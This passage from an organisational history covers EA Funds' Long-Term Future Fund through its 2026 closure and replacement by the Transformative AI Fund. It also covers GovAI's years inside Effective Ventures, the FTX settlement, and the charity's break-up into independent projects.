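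Some grants may have done harm. Turner's colleagues Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid received $40,000 to turn the team's research into academic papers. The managers worried that better control of AI models would make the models more profitable and speed up their development. Zhang guessed that the grant was still the right decision. When readers asked for assurances that the fund would not support harmful work, the managers said they could not give strong ones.

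### The attempt to separate from Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022 and paid all of EA Funds' running costs. Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy while chairing the fund. Her supervisor there, Claire Zabel, was also an EV UK trustee and regularly advised Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds. Parikh reported that some fund managers wanted to give Open Philanthropy's opinions more weight than he or its own grantmaker thought necessary.

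In August 2023 EA Funds announced a separation from Open Philanthropy. Bergal would step down as chair, and Parikh would meet a different trustee. Open Philanthropy would add $2 for every $1 that others gave over six months, up to $3.5m, instead of making a fixed grant. The two organisations hoped that small projects would depend less on a single funder and that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy.

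This was a risk for the LTFF, which thought it could spend $1m a month well. Parikh expected donors to give about $120,000 a month, or $360,000 with the match. Donors claimed all $3.5m of the matching funds by 21 December, according to EA Funds (2023). They must therefore have given at least $1.75m in under five months, about three times the forecast rate.

By 2025 Open Philanthropy no longer paid for EA Funds' grantmaking, but it still covered running costs. Its *EA Funds operating expenses 2025* (2025) lists $602,000 for these costs, mainly the salaries of staff who handled operations and grant logistics. Open Philanthropy had less reason to influence which researchers the LTFF supported, but the LTFF still relied on its funding to process their grants.

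### The merger with CEA and the 2025 pause

EA Funds separated from CEA in 2020 so that each could concentrate on its own work. In 2025, as EV was closing down, the two decided to merge and leave EV together. CEA explained that EA Funds depended on EV more than most projects did, because it moved more than $10m a year across several countries under complex rules with only two full-time employees. CEA was already building finance and legal teams that could take over EV's role.

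The merger again gave one organisation control of both the movement's main community programmes and a fund that rival projects might apply to. In 2022, critics had objected to this kind of concentration. CEA admitted that managers working inside it might favour its interests and that it could not remove this bias entirely. It promised to spend each fund's money only on that fund's grants, not on CEA's running costs. This protected donors' money but did not assure rival projects of equal treatment.

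The move delayed payments to applicants. EV and CEA stopped processing new grant recommendations from 1 June to 31 July 2025. Managers could still evaluate applications during that time, but nobody would carry out legal checks or make payments on new recommendations. EA Funds (2025) warned that it would not process any request submitted after 9 May until at least 1 August. Someone who applied on 10 May therefore faced a wait of nearly twelve weeks before any payment, even if a manager recommended the grant quickly. One applicant received a recommendation on 31 May, sent in the legal documents on 2 June, and had to ask whether the payment would arrive before August.

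A two-month delay may be harder on an individual than on an established charity. Many LTFF applicants were individuals asking for a few months' living costs, and some might have taken another job rather than wait. EA Funds tried to limit the harm by handling urgent and promising applications first. EA Funds and CEA had planned to merge and leave EV on 1 July 2025, but they did not leave by then.

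### The closure and the Transformative AI Fund

On 11 August 2026, EA Funds announced it was closing the LTFF. One reason was that other funders had set up large programmes for AI safety, including the small grants to individuals that had once been the LTFF's speciality. By rough estimates, the LTFF gave $3m in 2025 and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $400m to AI safety. The managers also thought they could do more good elsewhere.

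Parikh gave another reason, which came from working inside a charity. The grants that most excited him often carried the most legal or reputational risk for CEA, because they went to individuals or for-profit companies, or supported work close to politics. They took disproportionate time, and he gradually came to consider only grants that CEA could easily handle. He thought CEA was being reasonable but did not want to keep making that compromise.

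The LTFF had about $3.7m left. EA Funds planned to give about $2.8m to existing applicants and other projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that Habryka had started. Evaluators on the platform rank projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Funders who want to support the same project share its cost in proportion to how much they are giving away overall. A funder giving away $2m and another giving away $1m would pay $60,000 and $30,000 towards a $90,000 project.

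Because donors had trusted the LTFF's managers, EA Funds wanted them to help decide where the remaining money went. Lightcone waived its usual fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter pointed out that personal ties were a bigger problem than fees, because the field was so small that the managers would probably be choosing among friends and former colleagues.

The other $0.9m or so went to start the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the LTFF within EA Funds. Lowe Lundin, who had led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the new fund full-time and was hiring a second grantmaker. Parikh advises it, and Loïc Watine has directed EA Funds since January 2026. EA Funds chose a new name because it thought the LTFF's reputation belonged to the people who had run it.

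EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000 for individuals and new projects, mostly to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. A few may address other questions, such as whether AI systems can be conscious. The fund supports biosecurity and nuclear work only where it involves AI. EA Funds expects donations from people made rich by AI to increase greatly, but thinks the field has too few organisations ready to use the money. A first grant of $25,000 can determine whether such an organisation gets started.

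Full-time staff should help with the delays, though Parikh doubts that full-time grantmakers can develop the deep knowledge that comes from running projects or doing research. The legal difficulties remain, because the new fund can still make the kinds of grants that troubled CEA. EA Funds said it was working with CEA on better procedures. The fund's page listed no grants in August 2026, and Giving What We Can accepted donations for the fund through *Effective Altruism Funds* without having evaluated it. EA Funds promised a first quarterly report before the end of the year, with figures on how quickly it answers applicants.

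## The Centre for the Governance of AI inside the charity, and the charity's break-up, 2021 to 2026

GovAI joined EV ten years after 80,000 Hours helped to found the charity, and always intended to leave. During its three years there, FTX went bankrupt and EV's trustees decided to close the charity down.

### Leaving Oxford

Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded GovAI in 2018 as part of the Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI says it grew out of a research group that began at Yale in 2016. In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI company. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, according to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, and GovAI decided to leave the university. EV UK's accounts date the move to November 2021.

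GovAI also expected to be freer outside the University of Oxford. When it announced its relaunch, it planned to do more to train newcomers, hold its first conference and perhaps make grants. It stayed in the building it already shared with its old institute and its new host.

GovAI joined EV because it did not yet have a charity of its own. Its *Conflict of Interest* described the sponsorship as a temporary way to operate while it registered as one. Ben Garfinkel, who had been with the group since Yale, became acting director and later director. Dafoe became president and advised GovAI while running a strategy and governance team at DeepMind.

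### Two boards and a president at DeepMind

EV's trustees had legal authority over GovAI. GovAI also had its own advisory board, whose recommendations were not binding but which GovAI promised to follow. The plan was for the board's members to become GovAI's trustees once GovAI was independent.

The advisory board had five members: Dafoe, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and the philosopher Toby Ord. McCauley was also a trustee of EV UK, as was Ord until July 2022. McCauley and Toner were directors of OpenAI. Three of the five advisers held senior positions at companies that GovAI's research might lead governments to restrain.

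When GovAI announced its plans, a reader asked how a centre partly led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of AI companies, which could affect the share price of DeepMind's owner. GovAI answered that anyone with a clear conflict of interest in a piece of research would stand aside from it, and that it took no money from private companies. It added that its policy work had rarely judged whether there should be more or less regulation.

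Recusal works for something like a ranking of AI companies, where the conflict of interest is obvious, but it does not help much with the choice of research topics, because nobody can see which papers a conflicted adviser discouraged. By April 2026 GovAI listed Dafoe only as an affiliate, which reduced the problem. The same page showed that Joslyn Barnhart, who led applied research at the relaunch, had also gone to Google DeepMind.

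### Research and training

In its first months under EV, GovAI hired staff and set up a policy team to study what governments and companies could do to make the arrival of advanced AI go better. It recruited its first group of early-career fellows, who spend three months on a research project. It also began hiring research scholars, who have a year to learn the field and pursue their own research.

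Three papers from the EV years show the kind of argument GovAI made. In May 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues published *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, a survey of experts at AI companies, universities and civil society groups. They asked 92 people about 50 possible safety practices, and 51 replied. About 98% of respondents agreed that companies should assess a model's risks before releasing it, test it for dangerous abilities and let outsiders audit it. The survey showed policymakers that these ideas had support both in the industry and among its critics. But Schuett and his colleagues chose whom to invite, and the people most worried about AI may have been the most likely to reply.

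Two months later Markus Anderljung, GovAI's head of policy, and many co-authors argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that the most capable models needed rules of their own, because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly, a developer could not reliably stop a released model from being misused, and a model could spread quickly once others copied or stole it. They wanted governments to develop safety standards, require developers to register and report, and make sure companies complied, possibly through licences. Some co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They knew how such models were built, but their employers might also gain from licences that smaller rivals would struggle to obtain.

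*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, which GovAI researchers wrote with others in February 2024, examined how a government could enforce such rules. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which regulators can count and only a few companies can make. Governments could therefore use chips to find out who is training large models, direct computing power towards beneficial uses, or block dangerous projects. The paper warned that careless versions of this policy could invade privacy and concentrate power. The policy also works less well as better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips.

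In the preface to its 2023 annual report, GovAI called that year its most productive yet. EV UK's accounts, *Effective Ventures Foundation*, show that GovAI released about 24 papers and reports in 2024, along with more than 15 opinion articles, blog posts and comments for policymakers. They also show that citations of its research rose from under 1,800 in 2023 to over 2,100 in 2024, and that it hosted 30 fellows in FY23 and 39 in FY24 and took on nine new research scholars in 2024.

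Applications grew much faster than places. About 300 people applied for the winter 2024 fellowship and more than 1,500 for winter 2025. The 2025 fellowship had roughly 30 places, so about one applicant in fifty got in. Fellows rated the programme 9.4 out of 10 when asked if they would recommend it. GovAI's stated aim is to help governments and companies make better decisions, and none of these figures measures whether it did. But the demand for places is good evidence that GovAI had become one of the main ways into the field.

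### GovAI's money

GovAI had its own restricted fund throughout its time at EV:

| Year | Charities included | Income | Spending | Left at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY22, from November 2021 | EV UK and EV US | £5.61m | £0.70m | £4.91m |
| FY23 | EV UK | £1.17m | £2.09m | £1.23m |
| FY24 | EV UK | £2.52m | £2.45m | £1.13m |
| FY25, to November 2024 | EV UK | £0.28m | £1.40m | nil |

The accounts show a drop after FY22 mostly because the later figures leave out EV US. EV UK held £2.15m of the £4.91m left in June 2022, and EV US held the rest. Later spending may also be higher than the table shows, for the same reason. GovAI spent £1.4m in its last four and a half months, well above its usual rate, so that figure probably includes money GovAI took with it when it left.

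Open Philanthropy gave GovAI $2.5m through the charity, over two years, for research and training. According to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, GovAI had received just under $3m from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and more than $170,000 from EA Funds by July 2022. These sums come to about half of GovAI's FY22 income at the exchange rates of the time, and some of the money may have arrived before GovAI joined EV. Other donors must have supplied the rest of that income. GovAI had also thanked the Centre for Emerging Risk Research, another funder of work on AI.

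### BlueDot Impact, Forethought and the AI Safety Communications Centre

BlueDot Impact runs online courses for people who want to work on major global problems and is best known for its courses on AI safety. It spent £417,000 through EV UK in FY23 and £539,000 in the eight months before it left in February 2024.

Forethought changed its subject while at EV. In FY22 it worked mainly on *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill's book on why the distant future matters morally, and spent £1.7m on marketing. In FY24 it tried out research on a possibly rapid transition to superintelligent AI, then made this its central focus and hired a new executive director. Its paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argued that AI might compress a century of technological change into a decade, and that people should prepare for the resulting problems beforehand. Forethought also studied how countries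 might jointly govern a project to build AGI. Its spending through EV UK fell from £1.7m in FY23 to £600,000 in FY24.

The AI Safety Communications Centre put journalists in touch with experts on AI safety. EV UK's lists of funds for FY23 to FY25 have no separate entry for it, so its cost is unknown.

### FTX's gifts and the settlement

The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave EV UK £1.48m in FY22 and much more to EV US. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had been an EV UK trustee since July 2021, and MacAskill, another trustee, advised the foundation. Both stood aside from EV's decisions about FTX after the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022.

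This left few people to make those decisions. Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned as a trustee on 11 February 2023, and nobody new joined until 23 May. In between, the only EV UK trustees who could deal with FTX matters were Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy and McCauley, who were responsible for both handling the bankruptcy and overseeing about a dozen projects.

The Charity Commission opened a statutory inquiry, its most serious kind of investigation, in December 2022. In May 2024 it reported that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently to protect the charity's funds and had complied with their legal duties.

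By then EV had settled with the managers of FTX's bankruptcy. In December 2023, Effective Ventures' *EV updates* announced that the two charities had paid $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. EV UK recorded £3.34m of this, about a sixth, and EV US paid the rest. The money came either originally from FTX or from a donor who agreed to this use, so EV did not use ordinary gifts to GovAI or 80,000 Hours.

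EV also commissioned the law firm Mintz to investigate its ties to FTX. Mintz interviewed dozens of people and found no evidence that anyone at EV had known about the fraud. Jason Halperin, the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, confirmed this publicly the day after the announcement. EV did not publish the report, citing legal privilege and interviewees' confidentiality, so the public has no detailed account of whether EV's leaders missed warning signs.

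### What the crisis cost the AI projects

GovAI does not appear to have lost any FTX money. Its spending roughly tripled in the year FTX failed, although its first year at EV had lasted only eight months. The LTFF had less to give away and rejected applications it would once have funded. 80,000 Hours lost its chief executive to EV. Some EV projects had already spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but never paid, so EV had to cover the shortfall from general funds.

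Legal work cost EV UK more than its share of the settlement. The two charities together recorded £367,000 of professional fees among their support costs in FY22. EV UK alone recorded £1.94m in FY23 and £1.74m in FY24. The fees rose partly because of FTX and partly because the charity was rewriting its policies and preparing projects to leave. Projects probably paid part of these fees through EV's charges for central services.

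The crisis also took up time, and in late 2022 staff needed central approval for any public statement about FTX. EV relaxed this rule in February 2023. GovAI had called its sponsorship temporary in 2021 but was still sponsored by EV three years later. Setting up a charity is slow, but the crisis probably added to the delay, because EV UK had appointed its legal counsel only four months before FTX's bankruptcy.

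### The decision to break up

In November 2023 EV UK's trustees decided to turn every project into an independent organisation and to take on no new projects. EV announced the decision alongside the settlement and expected the process to take one to two years. It argued that hosting had helped projects start quickly, but that many were now well established. It also argued that FTX had shown how trouble at one project or donor could affect all the other projects.

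In the discussion that followed, one commenter thought the projects had been run so separately that they gained little from a shared legal body. The commenter also pointed out that projects with different legal risks had to share one policy, which left some too cautious and others too exposed, and shared the older worry that part-time trustees could not oversee so many projects. EV's leaders largely agreed, and most of the projects wanted to leave. Readers suspected that the Charity Commission had forced the decision, but Rob Gledhill, who was about to become EV UK's chief executive, said it had not.

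Others were surprised, including one reader who had seen the arguments against fiscal sponsorship and did not find them decisive. Another asked why EV could not copy Alphabet, Google's parent company, which owns many different businesses. A third explained that such a parent is usually protected from its subsidiaries' debts only if they are genuinely separate companies. EV's projects would have had to become nearly independent to get the same protection, and would then have lost most of the benefit of sharing a charity.

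The most practical objection was that each new organisation would need its own board members. One commenter thought that even a small board should have five, so that it could still function when some resigned or had conflicts. Across the whole movement this meant several hundred seats, some for lawyers and accountants, who were in short supply. The commenter was replying to a proposal that nobody should hold a leadership post or board seat at more than one effective altruism organisation, and saw a tension between that rule and having many small organisations. 80,000 Hours later illustrated the problem, since Anna Weldon of CEA sat on both of its boards.

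Several people thought the movement still needed a host for young projects. They wanted it to be a separate organisation, with board members chosen for their skill and free time rather than their prominence in the movement.

### The projects leave

CEA said that leaving would require it to set up new legal bodies, hire operations staff and sort out visas and intellectual property. Money had to move as well. In FY25 EV UK made grants of £4.9m to Giving What We Can's new British charity. According to *Effective Ventures Foundation*, the projects left on these dates:

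| Project | Main work | Spending through EV UK in FY24 | Left EV UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | advice to large donors | £1.36m, to February | 1 February 2024 |
| BlueDot Impact | online courses | £0.54m, to February | 29 February 2024 |
| Giving What We Can | giving pledges | £0.60m, excluding grants | 31 August 2024 |
| GovAI | AI governance research and training | £2.45m | 15 November 2024 |
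| Forethought | research on superintelligence | £0.60m | 28 February 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | career advice | £4.39m | 31 March 2025 |
| Non-trivial | fellowship for teenagers | £0.56m | 11 April 2025 |

All seven left within a year and a half of the decision, no later than EV had estimated. GovAI then moved from Oxford to London, where it opened an office in June 2025 and hoped to work more closely with government, companies and other researchers. Garfinkel still leads GovAI.

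GovAI now runs its own administration. Its core team in 2021 included one operations manager. By April 2026, its staff page listed at least ten people in operations, personnel and executive support. Part of this increase came from GovAI's overall growth, but some of these people do work that EV's central staff used to do.

### What was left of EV

The Centre for Effective Altruism, the largest project, took the longest to leave Effective Ventures. In January 2024 it expected to leave within 12 to 24 months, but two years later it was still there, as was EA Funds, which was merging with it. EV UK also repeatedly postponed its own closure. In its FY24 accounts it expected to wind down "in 2025 or beyond", and in the next year's accounts it expected to do so in 2026 or beyond.

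In June 2025 EV UK still had £17.8m, down from £43.3m a year earlier. CEA's fund held £6.2m and EA Funds' grantmaking fund held £4.0m. Another £6m was in Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that EV had bought for £15m in 2022 to host conferences. GovAI had paid about £11,700 towards the house's running costs over two years. EV sold the house for £6m in November 2025, after recording a loss of £8.6m on it.

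EV UK was still on the charity register in June 2026, around the time CEA had hoped to become independent. The accounts for the year ending that month, which should show whether CEA had left by then, are not due until 2027.
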